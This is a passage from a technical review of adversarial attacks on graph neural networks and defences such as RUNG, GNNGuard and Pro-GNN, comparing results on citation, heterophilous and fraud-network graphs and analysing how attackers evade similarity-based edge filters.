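| RUNG-ℓ1 | 84.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 53.3 | 14.0 |
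| RUNG | 84.0 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 |
| Feature-only | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |

The standard deviations are mostly between 5 and 11 points, but the pattern is clear. The absolute version withstands a few injected edges but fails against many, as the median example suggests. RUNG's performance barely declines, even when injected neighbours outnumber genuine ones two to one.

This looks inconsistent with the simulation, in which the bounded estimate moved to the outliers once they were in the majority. The results probably differ because RUNG measures each neighbour's distance from the node's own vector, which starts as a feature-only prediction. Dissimilar neighbours get a weight of zero whether there is one or a hundred. The protection therefore depends on the accuracy of that prediction. If the features point to the wrong class, the node's genuine neighbours look dissimilar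 and lose their weight, while neighbours from the wrong class keep theirs.

RUNG has only a limited advantage over the feature-only baseline. On single nodes, it did clearly better than the baseline only at the 20% budget, and on the whole test set the two were level by 40%. On Citeseer, whole-graph attacks brought RUNG down to the baseline's score of 67.7% at a 20% budget. Under heavy attack, RUNG mostly stops using the edges, which is sensible but loses the benefit of having a graph.

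The choice of γ matters a lot because a smaller γ deletes more edges, which improves robustness but can slightly reduce accuracy on the clean graph. Hou and colleagues picked the most robust setting among those that lowered clean accuracy by less than about 1%. A real defender has no attacked copy of the graph to measure robustness on, so the reported figures are somewhat optimistic.

When an attack added 100 new nodes to Citeseer, RUNG's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 51.1%, compared with 39.2% for the absolute version and 28.1% for a GCN. A model that ignored all edges would have kept its accuracy of 67.7%, so limiting the influence of dissimilar neighbours was not enough when the attacker also chose the new nodes' features.

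### Pruning by learned similarity

When y_ij is at least γ, RUNG gives the edge zero weight, which removes it for that layer. This is the same as a similarity filter with a cutoff, except that RUNG compares learned vectors instead of word lists. Hou and colleagues note that GNNGuard already prunes edges by cosine similarity, but describe its weighting as heuristic. RUNG, by contrast, derives its weights from its penalty.

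Pruning also helped TWIRLS, a model that uses an absolute penalty. When the attack budget was twice the target's number of neighbours, TWIRLS classified 12.0% of the attacked Cora-ML nodes correctly, and a variant with a cutoff classified 40.7% correctly. RUNG classified 69.3% correctly, so the cutoff explains only part of its advantage over TWIRLS.

Learned vectors can separate edges that word lists cannot. In the toy graph, the squared feature distance is 2 for both the genuine edge bc and the possible injected edge be, so no cutoff on feature distance can tell them apart. But the classifier from the first section scores b and c at 1 and e at −1. Across all the edges, the scores differ by at most 1 within a class and by at least 2 between classes. A cutoff of 1.5 on the score difference would delete ae, af and be if an attacker added them, and keep all six same-class edges. It would also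 delete the natural edge cf, which does no harm here. However, the toy classifier is right about every node, and real feature-only predictions are often wrong.

Dividing by the square root of the degree weakens the filter at well-connected nodes. Suppose the vectors at the two ends of an edge differ by a vector of length 4 and both nodes have degree d. Then y is 4 for d = 1 and 1 for d = 16. With γ = 2, RUNG deletes the edge between the poorly connected nodes but gives the edge between the well-connected ones a weight of 0.5, even though the vectors differ by the same amount. Well-connected nodes are harder to attack, so this may matter little for accuracy, but it makes the weight a poor score for identifying injected edges.

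RUNG also recomputes its edge weights at every layer, so an edge that one layer deletes can return in the next if other paths bring the two nodes' vectors closer together.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons are less favourable to both models. Ngo and colleagues tested them in a 2026 benchmark that attacks one node at a time, with edges mostly chosen against an undefended model. The table gives the share of correctly classified target nodes that the attacks flipped, averaged over seven attacks and the three citation networks, along with each model's training time. RUNG's average excludes Pubmed, where the experiments exceeded the 120-hour limit.

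| Model | Flipped, one edge | Flipped, five edges | Training time on Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | 5.5% | 17.6% | 1.9 s |
| RUNG | 18.8% | 33.2% | 130.5 s |
| ElasticGNN | 23.4% | 43.9% | 5.0 s |
| GCN-Jaccard | 24.8% | 50.9% | 1.2 s |

In Ngo and colleagues' tests, RUNG beat ElasticGNN and GCN-Jaccard, as expected, but lost clearly to GNNGuard. Hou and colleagues had found the opposite, with GNNGuard classifying 2.0% of single targets correctly at the 200% budget and RUNG 69.3%. The attacker's knowledge explains much of the difference, since GNNGuard does well against attacks computed for another model and badly against attacks computed for itself. It can't explain all of it, because RUNG also beat GNNGuard when Hou and colleagues ran transfer attacks on the whole test set, by 81.3% to 74.8% at a 20% budget on Cora-ML. Ngo and colleagues chose their targets differently and tuned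 each model on clean data alone, and either choice could have hurt RUNG.

RUNG's training times also conflict with the theory. Hou and colleagues calculate that its computation grows with graph size at the same rate as a GCN's. Ngo and colleagues measured 130.5 seconds on Cora and more than an hour on Pubmed, where GNNGuard needed 4.4 seconds.

*Hierarchical Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Network* (2025) found a much smaller gap between RUNG and GNNGuard, which scored 75.5% and 74.3% after Metattack changed 5% of Cora's edges. The paper's own model, which propagates uncertainty estimates along with the node vectors, reached 80.6%. The undefended GCN scored 55.3%, whereas other studies report 76.6% at this budget, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

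*Graph Representation Learning via Adaptive Expectile Aggregation* (2026) replaces the mean or median with expectiles, which minimise squared differences but weight neighbours above and below the estimate differently. Because the differences are squared, a neighbour's influence grows with its distance from the estimate, so a very dissimilar neighbour can still dominate. The paper tests the method on graphs with altered edges and noisy features, but its theorems concern how well expectiles distinguish classes and do not directly cover altered graphs.

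## Heterophilous graphs, where unlike neighbours are normal

Premise 1 of the detection argument, that clean edges mostly join nodes of the same class, fails in online transaction networks, where fraudsters connect to customers more often than to other fraudsters (*Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, 2025). Suppose a fraudulent account has links to one other fraudster and to eight customers whose features differ from its own. A similarity filter would mark eight of its nine genuine edges as suspicious. After pruning, the classifier would have to rely almost entirely on the account's own profile, which the fraudster wrote.

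The edges an attacker adds to such a network may also look harmless. Suppose the classifier has learned that an account dealing almost entirely with customers is probably fraudulent. A fraudster can break that pattern by linking to other fraudsters. These edges join similar nodes, so the filter keeps them.

The Laplacian penalty has the same problem. If the features were a one-hot code of the class, every edge between a fraudster and a customer would have a squared distance of 2, and every edge between two fraudsters a distance of 0. Under the simplified Pro-GNN objective, with only closeness and the penalty, the genuine fraudster–customer edges get weight 1 − λ/2 and the injected edges between fraudsters keep weight 1. At λ = 2, the defender deletes every genuine fraudster–customer edge and keeps all the injected ones.

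### When joining like nodes does the damage

Zhu and colleagues prove in their first theorem that a single change to a homophilous graph raises the attack loss only if it lowers homophily. Their second theorem uses the same linear two-layer model and class-coded features but allows the homophily h to be below 1/C, where C is the number of classes. The result then depends on the target's degree d and on d_a, the degree of the node at the other end of the changed edge.

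- If d ≤ C − 2, only changes that lower homophily harm the target, as before.
- If d > C − 2 but d_a < (d + 2)(C − 1)/(d − C + 2), the same is true.
- If d > C − 2, d_a is at or above that value, and

  h < [d_a(d − C + 2) − (d + 2)(C − 1)] / [(d + 1) · C · d_a],

  only changes that raise homophily harm the target. The attacker must add a same-class edge or delete a cross-class one.

With five classes and a target that has ten neighbours, the threshold for d_a is 12 · 4/7 = 6.9, so the other node needs at least seven neighbours. If it has ten, h must be below (70 − 48)/550 = 0.04, so fewer than one neighbour in 25 shares a node's class. If it has only seven, h must be below 0.003. However many neighbours it has, the limit on h never exceeds 7/55 = 0.127.

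Two opposing effects produce these conditions. Because the model averages twice, a new edge from target v to node u brings in both u and u's neighbours. Node u counts towards its own class. Its neighbours, in a heterophilous graph, count less towards u's class than towards any other class, including v's. If u and v belong to different classes, the net push away from v's true class is proportional to

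1/(d + 1) + 1/(d_a + 1) − [d_a/(d_a + 1)] · (1 − Ch)/(C − 1).

The first two terms come from u itself and the last comes from its neighbours. If u belongs to v's class, the whole expression changes sign. The next table gives the value of the expression for C = 5, d = 10 and h = 0, the most heterophilous case possible. A positive value means harm to the target.

| Neighbours of the other node | Adding a cross-class edge | Adding a same-class edge |
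|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | −0.47 |
| 3 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| 7 | −0.003 | 0.003 |
| 10 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 | −0.15 | 0.15 |

So even in this extreme graph, a cross-class edge to a node with one neighbour would do three times as much damage as a same-class edge to a hub with 100. Most graphs have many nodes with few neighbours, so real attackers who can choose their edges seldom have a reason to use the third case.

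The third case can hardly arise in the study's two heterophilous graphs. Snap, a sample of a patent citation network, has five classes, an h of 0.134 and about five neighbours per node. A target with ten neighbours can never meet the condition there, because 0.134 is above the limit of 0.127. A target with 20 neighbours would need a partner with at least 31 neighbours. FB100, a Facebook friendship network, has two classes and an h of 0.531, which is slightly above 1/C, so the third case cannot arise. Zhu and colleagues classify it as heterophilous, but its edges are close to random with respect to class.

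The theorem also assumes that a node's cross-class neighbours are spread evenly over the other classes. This always holds in the fraud network, which has only two classes. It fails in a graph with many classes where each class links mainly to particular others, so there the theorem does not determine which edges are harmful.

### True classes and predicted classes

Zhu and colleagues checked the theorem by letting Nettack change one edge per target, as in their test on the citation networks. Every effective change on both graphs added an edge. The last column of the table, calculated from h, is the share of the graph's own edges that join different classes.

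| Graph | Effective changes | Joined different predicted classes | Joined different true classes | Clean edges joining different classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB100 | 112 | 100% | 50% | 47% |
| Snap | 51 | 100% | 65% | 87% |

The predicted classes come from a GCN trained on the clean graph, the kind of model Nettack uses to plan its attack. Almost all the nodes that Nettack attached to its targets had one or two neighbours, and none had more than five, so the second theorem predicts that all the added edges join different classes. Whenever the GCN had classified the attached node correctly, its true class differed from the target's. In the exceptions, Nettack linked the target to a node of the same class that the GCN had misclassified.

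Such errors are common because the GCN is weak on these graphs. On clean data it correctly classified 54% of test nodes in FB100, which has two classes, and 27% in Snap, which has five.

The last two columns matter most to a defender. On FB100, injected edges joined different classes about as often as genuine ones, so even perfect knowledge of the labels would not help detect them. On Snap, injected edges were *less* likely than genuine ones to join different classes, so treating cross-class edges as suspicious would flag genuine edges at a higher rate than injected ones.

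Zhu and colleagues do not report how many clean edges also join different predicted classes, so the false-alarm rate is unknown, although the 100% detection rate makes predicted classes look like a better signal. If an attacker has already poisoned the graph, the defender also has no clean graph on which to train the GCN.

Feature similarity did badly in the same study. Zhu and colleagues let Nettack make as many changes to each target node as the node had neighbours, then retrained the models. GNNGuard, which prunes and reweights edges by cosine similarity, fell from 67.2% to 0.6% on FB100, while a feature-only baseline scored 57.8%. On Cora, GNNGuard fell only from 77.2% to 58.3%.

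On the unattacked FB100 graph, GNNGuard beat the GCN by 11 points, so weighting edges by similarity did not discard what the classifier needed. However, it failed to separate Nettack's edges from the rest. GNNGuard did much better against Metattack, an untargeted attack, which lowered its accuracy on FB100 only from 65.7% to 60.9% with a budget of 20% of the edges. Metattack also did little damage to the undefended GCN, which lost less than two points.

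### The 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues ran a larger test, a benchmark of six graphs that includes Chameleon and Squirrel. The benchmark used more than 453,000 training runs, about 354,500 to choose hyperparameters and 99,000 for attacks and defences.

Ngo and colleagues tested four undefended and nine defended models against seven attacks, each of which changed between one and five edges at a target. For each graph except the largest, they drew five random splits, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing, and repeated each test three times per split. They deliberately left out attacks designed to get around a particular defence.

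Each run attacked 50 nodes that the model had classified correctly before the attack. Ten had the most neighbours, ten the fewest, ten the largest classification margin and ten the smallest, and the last ten were chosen at random. The reported figure is the attack success rate, the share of these targets whose prediction changed.

Against undefended models, changing one edge flipped the predictions for 34.0% of targets on the heterophilous graphs and 27.8% on the citation networks. Changing five edges flipped 46.9% on the heterophilous graphs and 52.2% on the citation networks. The ranking of the attacks differed even more between the two kinds of graph. Nettack's average rank among seven attacks was 1.64 on the citation networks and 5.48 on Chameleon and Squirrel. Against a GCN on Chameleon, a single edge chosen by Nettack flipped 3.1% of targets, compared with 62.4% for FGA, an attack that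 follows the gradient of the loss.

L¹D-RND, a naive attack that uses no gradients, did almost as well as FGA on the heterophilous graphs, with an average rank of 2.33, but came last on the citation networks. It randomly either connects the target to the best-connected node in a random sample or removes an edge to a neighbour with large feature values around it.

These results limit how far we can generalise Zhu and colleagues' finding that attacks use poorly connected nodes, because that finding is about Nettack, one of the weakest attacks on Chameleon and Squirrel. An attack that links targets to hubs is closer to the third case of the theorem. Ngo and colleagues do not report which classes the injected edges joined, so it is unclear whether the stronger attacks raised or lowered homophily.

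The next table gives the attack success rate for five of the defended models when one edge is changed, averaged over the seven attacks. The first number in each entry is for evasion, where the model keeps the weights it learned on the clean graph, and the second is for poisoning, where it is retrained on the attacked graph. RobustGCN represents each node by a Gaussian distribution instead of a single vector, and NoisyGNN adds random noise inside the network.

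| Model | Cora | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | 7.4 / 8.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 31.4 / 31.4 |
| RUNG | 18.6 / 18.8 | 1.3 / 12.3 | 1.7 / 13.6 |
| ElasticGNN | 22.5 / 25.7 | 13.0 / 22.9 | 15.6 / 25.1 |
| RobustGCN | 26.8 / 30.2 | 25.0 / 31.6 | 26.3 / 33.7 |
| NoisyGNN | 23.7 / 26.1 | 45.9 / 49.8 | 57.4 / 61.8 |

Lower numbers in Ngo and colleagues' table are better for the defender, because the figures are rates of successful attack. The success rates of the seven separate attacks on RUNG for Squirrel average 1.65%, which is exactly the table's entry. The caption says "Higher is better", and an appendix describes RUNG's fall from 18.63% on the citation networks to 1.47% on the heterophilous graphs as a decline in the defence. In the main text, however, Ngo and colleagues interpret the figures correctly and conclude that defences are more effective on the heterophilous graphs.

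### Why zero attack success is not accuracy

GNNGuard scores perfectly on Chameleon, but Ngo and colleagues found that it had pruned all of the graph's edges. This leaves a feature-only baseline, so the attack success rate is zero whatever the attacker does.

The attack success rate doesn't measure how many nodes the model classified correctly before the attack. A classifier that assigns every Chameleon article to the same class would be right about 20% of the time if the five classes were equal in size. The benchmark would pick its 50 targets from the articles it classified correctly, and no attack would flip any of them, so the success rate would be zero despite the low accuracy.

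Comparing defences requires both clean accuracy and attack success rate. If the targets were a random sample of the correctly classified nodes, accuracy under attack would be the clean accuracy times one minus the success rate. A model with 70% clean accuracy and a 20% success rate against it would keep 56% accuracy. A model with 40% clean accuracy and a success rate of zero would keep 40%, yet it would rank higher in a benchmark that used only success rate.

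GNNGuard's result on Squirrel is odd in another way. Five of the seven attacks flipped 35.7% of its targets with one edge and 34.8% to 35.7% with five, and the figures were identical for evasion and poisoning. If the injected edges had caused the flips, five edges should have flipped more targets than one edge did. The cause probably lies elsewhere in the procedure, so neither graph gives a usable estimate of GNNGuard's robustness.

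The same effect may partly explain RUNG's low evasion rates. RUNG gives no weight to a neighbour whose vector is far from the node's, and on a heterophilous graph that could apply to most neighbours. Its higher poisoning rates may include some noise from retraining. Under Nettack on Squirrel, for instance, its poisoning rate stayed between 6.5% and 6.9% as the budget rose from one edge to five.

Ngo and colleagues write that GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard both collapse under heterophily because neighbours there are naturally dissimilar. This explanation fits GNNGuard's results on Chameleon. They have no results for GCN-Jaccard on either heterophilous graph because an implementation error kept it out of those tests.

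### Keeping a node's own features apart

Zhu and colleagues propose processing a node's own vector separately from its neighbours' vectors, which requires no edge scoring. A GCN averages them together, so the node's own vector counts for less as an attacker adds neighbours. Models designed for heterophilous graphs often keep the two separate. GraphSAGE, for example, concatenates the node's vector with the average of its neighbours' vectors and learns different weights for each.

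Their third theorem compares a GCN-style layer with one that computes

((1 − α)Ā + αI) X W,

where Ā averages over the neighbours alone and α is a fixed weight on the node's own vector. At α = 1/(1 + d_a) the two layers are the same. If α is larger and h is above 1/C, the harmful changes covered by the first theorem raise the attack loss strictly less than they do for the GCN-style layer.

In the toy graph, the injected edge ae lowers node a's plain average by 0.58. With α = ½, the value falls by only 0.33, from 1.5 to 1.17. With α = 1, it would not fall at all, but the model would be a feature-only baseline.

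The theorem requires h > 1/C, so it offers no guarantee on heterophilous graphs, and the evidence for them is experimental. This table gives accuracy on the nodes Nettack targets, before and after the attack. GCN-SVD trains a GCN on a low-rank approximation of the adjacency matrix, and GraphSAGE-SVD does the same with GraphSAGE.

| Model | Cora | FB100 | Snap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.8 → 18.3 | 56.1 → 0.0 | 30.6 → 2.2 |
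| GNNGuard | 77.2 → 58.3 | 67.2 → 0.6 | 28.3 → 9.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 82.2 → 36.7 | 60.0 → 33.9 | 24.4 → 16.7 |
| APPNP | 72.2 → 58.3 | 58.9 → 36.7 | 28.3 → 25.0 |
| GPR-GNN | 82.2 → 21.7 | 56.7 → 2.8 | 27.8 → 4.4 |
| CPGNN | 81.7 → 47.2 | 66.1 → 49.4 | 28.9 → 21.7 |
| GCN-SVD | 75.6 → 53.3 | 50.6 → 41.7 | 27.8 → 25.0 |
| GraphSAGE-SVD | 77.2 → 71.7 | 60.0 → 60.0 | 27.2 → 26.7 |
| Feature-only | 64.4 | 57.8 | 30.0 |

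Without any explicit defence, GraphSAGE kept far more of its accuracy on FB100 than the GCN did. With the low-rank step added, GraphSAGE-SVD lost no accuracy and beat GCN-SVD by 18 points. But the feature-only baseline was harder to beat. GraphSAGE-SVD led it by 2.2 points on FB100, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 2.8, and did worse than it on Snap. GraphSAGE-SVD had a clear lead only on Cora, of about seven points.

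The two heterophilous graphs are also poor tests of whether a model can use edges robustly. On Snap, the best model on clean data was barely more accurate than the feature-only baseline, so the edges helped very little even before the attack. FB100 is a better test, because GNNGuard and CPGNN gained eight or nine points from its edges before the attack.

These scores depend on which attacks the researchers ran. Zhu and colleagues therefore also computed certificates, which bound what any attack of a given size can do. They classified the nodes in many randomly altered copies of each graph, took the majority vote for each node, and calculated how many edge additions and deletions that vote would withstand. On Snap, the average correctly classified node could withstand 1.68 added edges with APPNP and 0.06 with a GCN. On FB100 the figures were 1.92 and 1.14. A feature-only model would withstand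 any number of added edges, even if it were inaccurate, so a certificate, like an attack success rate, can mislead unless it is read together with accuracy.

### Other measures of similarity

Zhang and Zitnik anticipated the problem with features, so GNNGuard can instead compare nodes' structural roles, which are the patterns of links around them. Two nodes with very different features may still have similar structural roles.

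This helps only if linked nodes have similar roles. A fraudster with hundreds of customers is a hub, while most customers have only a few links, so a role-based filter would also flag the genuine edges between them. The filter can also miss injected edges, as the toy graph shows. Nodes a and e are in mirror-image positions, each in a triangle with one node that connects to the other triangle. Their roles are identical before and after the attacker joins them, so the injected edge gets a perfect score. In the attacked graph, the genuine edge ab scores lower because it joins a node with three links to a node with two.

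Another option is to change which frequencies the model uses. Repeated averaging keeps the patterns that vary slowly along edges, which contain the class information in a homophilous graph. A mid-frequency filter does not require neighbours to be alike. It computes X − Â²X, which subtracts the two-step neighbourhood average from each node's features. This multiplies an eigenvector of I − Â with eigenvalue λ by 1 − (1 − λ)², which is 1 at λ = 1 and 0 at λ = 0 and λ = 2.

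In the clean toy graph, the pattern that separates the two classes has an eigenvalue of 0.14, so the filter keeps only 26% of it. The filter keeps all of the difference between a and b, which has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 and carries no class information. A fixed mid-frequency filter therefore makes sense only when the classes vary at medium frequencies, and a defender would have to establish that from a graph an attacker may have altered.

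Letting the model learn its own frequencies did not help in Zhu and colleagues' tests. GPR-GNN learns a weight for each power of the averaging matrix, so it can represent the filter above by giving weight 1 to the features and −1 to the two-step average. With weights learned from the poisoned graph, its accuracy under Nettack was 2.8% on FB100 and 4.4% on Snap, hardly better than the GCN's. This is evidence against learned filters, but a filter fixed in advance might do better.

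### LHS and RGDM on Chameleon and Actor

LHS, short for latent homophilic structures, serves the same purpose by learning a new graph in which linked nodes resemble each other and running the graph convolution on that graph. Wang and colleagues used it as the base classifier for RGDM, their method of adding artificial labelled nodes to an attacked graph, and tested the combination on Chameleon and the Actor network. The table gives accuracy after Metattack, first for LHS alone and then with the added nodes.

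| Edges changed | Chameleon | Actor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.3 → 74.0 | 38.9 → 41.8 |
| 15% | 71.9 → 73.0 | 36.8 → 39.0 |
| 25% | 70.0 → 72.4 | 35.4 → 37.9 |

LHS alone lost only 2.3 points of accuracy on Chameleon and 3.5 on Actor when the attacker changed a quarter of the edges. Adding the artificial nodes raised accuracy by one to three points throughout, but the gain was about as large on the clean graphs, so most of it is unrelated to the attack. On Actor, the combined method lost 3.9 points to the attack, slightly more than LHS alone.

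There are reasons to be cautious about the scores on both graphs. The Actor scores are close to the 36% that Delarue and colleagues obtained from features alone, although on different splits, so the edges may contribute little. The Chameleon scores are far above the roughly 35% that a GCN reaches on the filtered version, which suggests that Wang and colleagues used the original with its duplicate articles. Changing a quarter of the edges may still leave many duplicates recognisable by their links. Metattack also uses a GCN to choose its changes, which may be a poor guide to what would harm LHS.

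Wang and colleagues warn that their low-rank penalty could discard useful information on a strongly heterophilous graph, where the class signal may not lie in the strongest directions of the internal vectors. To reduce this risk, they exempt some of the strongest directions from the penalty and choose how many by cross-validation.

### Judging an edge by the usual class pairings

None of these remedies replaces similarity as a way of finding injected edges. A natural candidate is to check whether an edge joins two classes that are usually linked in the graph. If D_k is the total degree of class k and |E| is the number of edges, random wiring would give about D_k D_l/(2|E|) edges between two different classes k and l, and D_k²/(4|E|) edges inside class k. Dividing the actual number of edges by the expected number shows which pairings are rare.

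Suppose a transaction network has 700 edges between fraudsters and customers, 280 between customers and 20 between fraudsters, so its homophily ratio is 0.3. An attacker then adds 50 edges between pairs of fraudsters, equal to 5% of the original edges.

| Pairing | Clean edges | Ratio to expected, clean | Ratio to expected, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster–customer | 700 | 1.50 | 1.39 |
| Customer–customer | 280 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
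| Fraudster–fraudster | 20 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

Edges between fraudsters are still the rarest pairing relative to chance, although the attack has nearly tripled their ratio of observed to expected edges. Deleting them all would remove the 50 injected edges and 20 genuine ones, so 71% of the deletions would be correct. A similarity filter would keep these 70 edges and remove the 700 that define the network. On a homophilous graph, flagging the rarest pairing means flagging cross-class edges, so premise 1 is a special case of this rule.

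However, the example assumes the defender has every label. If only 10% of the accounts had labels, about ten of the 1,050 edges would be labelled at both ends, and on average fewer than one of those would join two fraudsters. The defender would have to estimate the pairings from predicted classes, which are unreliable on the graphs where this signal is needed.

CPGNN, one of the models in the table of Nettack results, learns the pairings along with the classifier. It starts with a belief about each node's class based on features, then repeats

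R ← R⁽⁰⁾ + A R H̄,

where R holds the current beliefs, R⁽⁰⁾ the initial ones, and H̄ is a learned matrix of how strongly a neighbour in one class counts towards each other class. In the fraud network, H̄ might contain −0.4 for equal classes and 0.4 for different ones. A neighbour that is probably a customer, with beliefs of −0.3 for fraudster and 0.3 for customer, then adds 0.24 to a node's fraudster score. A neighbour that is probably a fraudster subtracts 0.24.

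The model therefore handles unlike neighbours correctly but still gives an injected edge full weight. Three fraudulent neighbours cancel out three customers, just as cross-class neighbours cancel out same-class ones in a GCN. The results fit this account. On FB100, CPGNN kept 49.4% accuracy under Nettack, where the GCN kept none, but the feature-only baseline scored 57.8%. CPGNN did better against a 20% Metattack on the same dataset, scoring 61.6% to the baseline's 56.6%. Zhu and colleagues did not use the learned pairings to score or prune edges, so their results test the idea only indirectly.

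Their counts of Nettack's edges allow a rough check of the simplest version, which looks only at whether an edge joins nodes of the same class. On FB100 neither kind of pairing is unusual, since about half of both the genuine and the injected edges join different classes. On Snap, the suspicious edges would be those within a class, which make up 35% of the injected edges and 13% of the genuine ones. But only 18 of these same-class edges are injected, and about 1,600 are genuine. If a defender knew every true class and deleted all same-class edges, about 1% of the deleted edges would be injected, and the other 33 injected edges would remain.

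## Attackers who keep neighbours similar

Premise 5 of the detection argument is that the attacker does not pick edges or features that look ordinary. A similarity filter is still useful without this premise if ordinary-looking edges do much less damage, because an attacker who knows about the filter then needs a larger budget. If such edges do nearly as much damage, the filter stops only attackers who ignore it.

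In the toy graph, an attacker could add eight edges between the classes. A Jaccard filter with a threshold of 0 deletes six of them and keeps af and cd, which both have a similarity of 1/4. As an earlier section showed, the attacker can then switch from ad to af at node a, which does about 30% less damage. The attacker also can't bring a's average to zero anymore, because that takes ad, ae and af together and the filter keeps only af.

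Cora gives an attacker, who needs only a handful of papers, far more choice. Two random lists of 20 words share a word about a quarter of the time, so about 500 of the roughly 2,000 papers on other topics would pass the filter for any given target.

A defender could combine the simplified Pro-GNN objective with the Jaccard filter. At the strength used earlier (λ = 4/3), the objective deletes af and cd but keeps be, which the filter deletes. Together they block all eight edges and keep every genuine one. On a real graph, the similarities of genuine and injected edges overlap so much that a rule loose enough to keep most genuine edges would probably not block all 2,000 candidates.

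### Attacks built for seven defences

Mujkanovic and colleagues measured how much protection remains when the attacker knows the defence. They sorted 49 proposed defences into categories and, before running any experiments, chose seven that covered the range: GCN-Jaccard, GNNGuard, Pro-GNN, GCN-SVD, RobustGCN, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. GRAND trains on copies of the graph with some nodes' features randomly set to zero, and Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbours with an approximate median.

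For each defence, they designed attacks with full knowledge of the model, its weights and its defensive steps, and compared these adaptive attacks with transfer attacks planned against an ordinary GCN. They tested both evasion and poisoning on Cora-ML and Citeseer. Attacks on the whole test set could change up to 15% of the edges, and attacks on single nodes could change up to twice as many edges as the target had neighbours.

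Their main measure for attacks on the whole test set compares a defence with the feature-only baseline. On a plot of accuracy against attack budget, the score is the area between the model's curve and a horizontal line at the baseline's accuracy, up to the budget at which they cross. Beyond that budget, a defender would do better to discard the graph. A score of 0% means the model is no better than the baseline, and 100% means perfect accuracy. For attacks on single nodes, they used the whole area under the curve.

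Adaptive attacks reduced these area scores by an average of 40% in relative terms, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others did about the same. Only GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, and neither scores edges by comparing their endpoints.

Many defences did poorly with their published settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned them for robustness while keeping clean accuracy constant. They tuned the GCN too. The comparison may still favour the defences, because an attack can show only that a model is no more robust than a certain level, and researchers have spent years improving attacks on GCNs.

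A first working attack on GCN-Jaccard took about half an hour to develop, compared with three days for GCN-SVD. The attacker leaves out the edges that the filter would delete. The edges it still added joined different classes as often as those in attacks on an undefended GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues also tested a cosine version of the filter on a citation graph with 169,000 papers. It gave some protection against a transfer attack, but under an adaptive attack it did slightly worse than the undefended GCN. That result comes from a single run.

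GNNGuard restricted the attacker more. The strongest attacks on it changed edges between nodes with very similar features, and these pairs shared a class more often than in attacks on the GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues take this as a hint that GNNGuard filters out some cross-class edges. But their counts include both added and deleted edges, and attacks on GNNGuard deleted unusually many. A deleted edge usually joins two similar nodes of the same class, so some of the difference may come from deletions rather than better-disguised additions.

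Pro-GNN was the hardest of the three to attack. At first, the altered graphs did harm only if the defender trained with the same random seed as the attacker's copy of the model. Planning the attack against several copies with different seeds largely solved this. Ignoring the low-rank term while planning saved a lot of computation without weakening the attack. Altered graphs designed for Pro-GNN also worked against several other defences.

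Defences that add a penalty to their training objective share a weakness, because the attacker can add the same penalty to the attack's objective. For the Laplacian penalty, this means preferring cross-class edges with a small squared distance, such as the edge be in the toy graph.

### Deleting genuine edges

All of these filters only remove existing edges, so none of them can restore an edge that an attacker has deleted. In the toy graph, node c has the natural cross-class neighbour f and a plain average of 0.75. Deleting the edge ac lowers the average to 0.33, and deleting bc as well lowers it to zero. GNNGuard's weights do not help, giving c an average of 0.81 before the attack, 0.29 after the first deletion and zero after the second. The combined filter that blocked all eight possible additions does not help either.

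Attacks mostly add edges, but Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the strongest attacks against GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC used the most deletions. This makes sense if a defence reduces the influence of dissimilar neighbours. The attacker's new edges then have less effect, and each similar genuine neighbour has more influence, so deleting the edge to one does more damage.

Pruning can also help the attacker by removing genuine edges. If a paper has four genuine neighbours and a filter wrongly removes the edge to one, the attacker needs to delete only three edges to isolate it. The most lenient Jaccard filter removes about 11% of Cora's edges, as estimated in an earlier section.

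Deletion is limited because a node with three neighbours has only three edges to delete. It also cannot flip the prediction for a node whose own features are clear and whose neighbours all share its class. Some defences, such as Pro-GNN's low-rank step, closeness to two-step paths and edge prediction by a language model, can restore missing edges because they give weight to pairs of nodes without an edge. But each can also create a wrong edge.

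### New nodes that resemble their targets

An attacker who adds new nodes can also choose their features. Suppose the attacker links a new node g to node a in the toy graph and can set each feature to any value from 0 to 1.

| Features of g | Score of g | Cosine similarity to a | a's average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | −2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1) | −1 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |

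The most harmful node has nothing in common with a. The least harmful is as similar to a as its genuine neighbour b, but it still lowers a's average from 1.33 to 1. An attacker therefore needs a larger budget when using nodes that are similar to a. It takes two of the most harmful nodes to bring a's average to zero and four of the middle kind, while no number of the least harmful can do it.

Chen and colleagues prove, for a simplified GNN, that each step of tuning an injected node's features for maximum damage either lowers its cosine similarity to the target or leaves it unchanged, so the resulting edges are easy to find. In the setting of their second theorem, where features encode only the class, two nodes of different classes always have a negative cosine similarity. Deleting every edge with a cosine similarity of zero or less would remove all the injected edges.

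Their remedy for the attacker is to add a term to the attack's objective:

(attack loss) − λ · (average homophily of the injected nodes).

The attacker minimises the whole expression, and a lower attack loss means more damage. Homophily is a node's feature similarity to its neighbourhood, as defined earlier, and λ sets its weight in the attack. Setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary attack. Chen and colleagues use a soft term because the ordinary attack ignores similarity so completely that a strict limit would rule out all of its edges.

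They tested 38 models on six graphs. The attacker could not see the target model's architecture or weights and planned the attack on an ordinary GCN. The next table shows results for ATDGIA, one of their injection attacks. Each entry gives the accuracy of the *best* model in a group, without and with the homophily term. The first group contains defences that filter or reweight edges by feature similarity. The second contains the most robust combinations, which use layer normalisation and adversarial training (training on deliberately altered inputs).

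| Graph | Similarity-based defences | Strongest combinations | Feature-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.1 → 42.2 | 85.4 → 76.9 | 61.8 |
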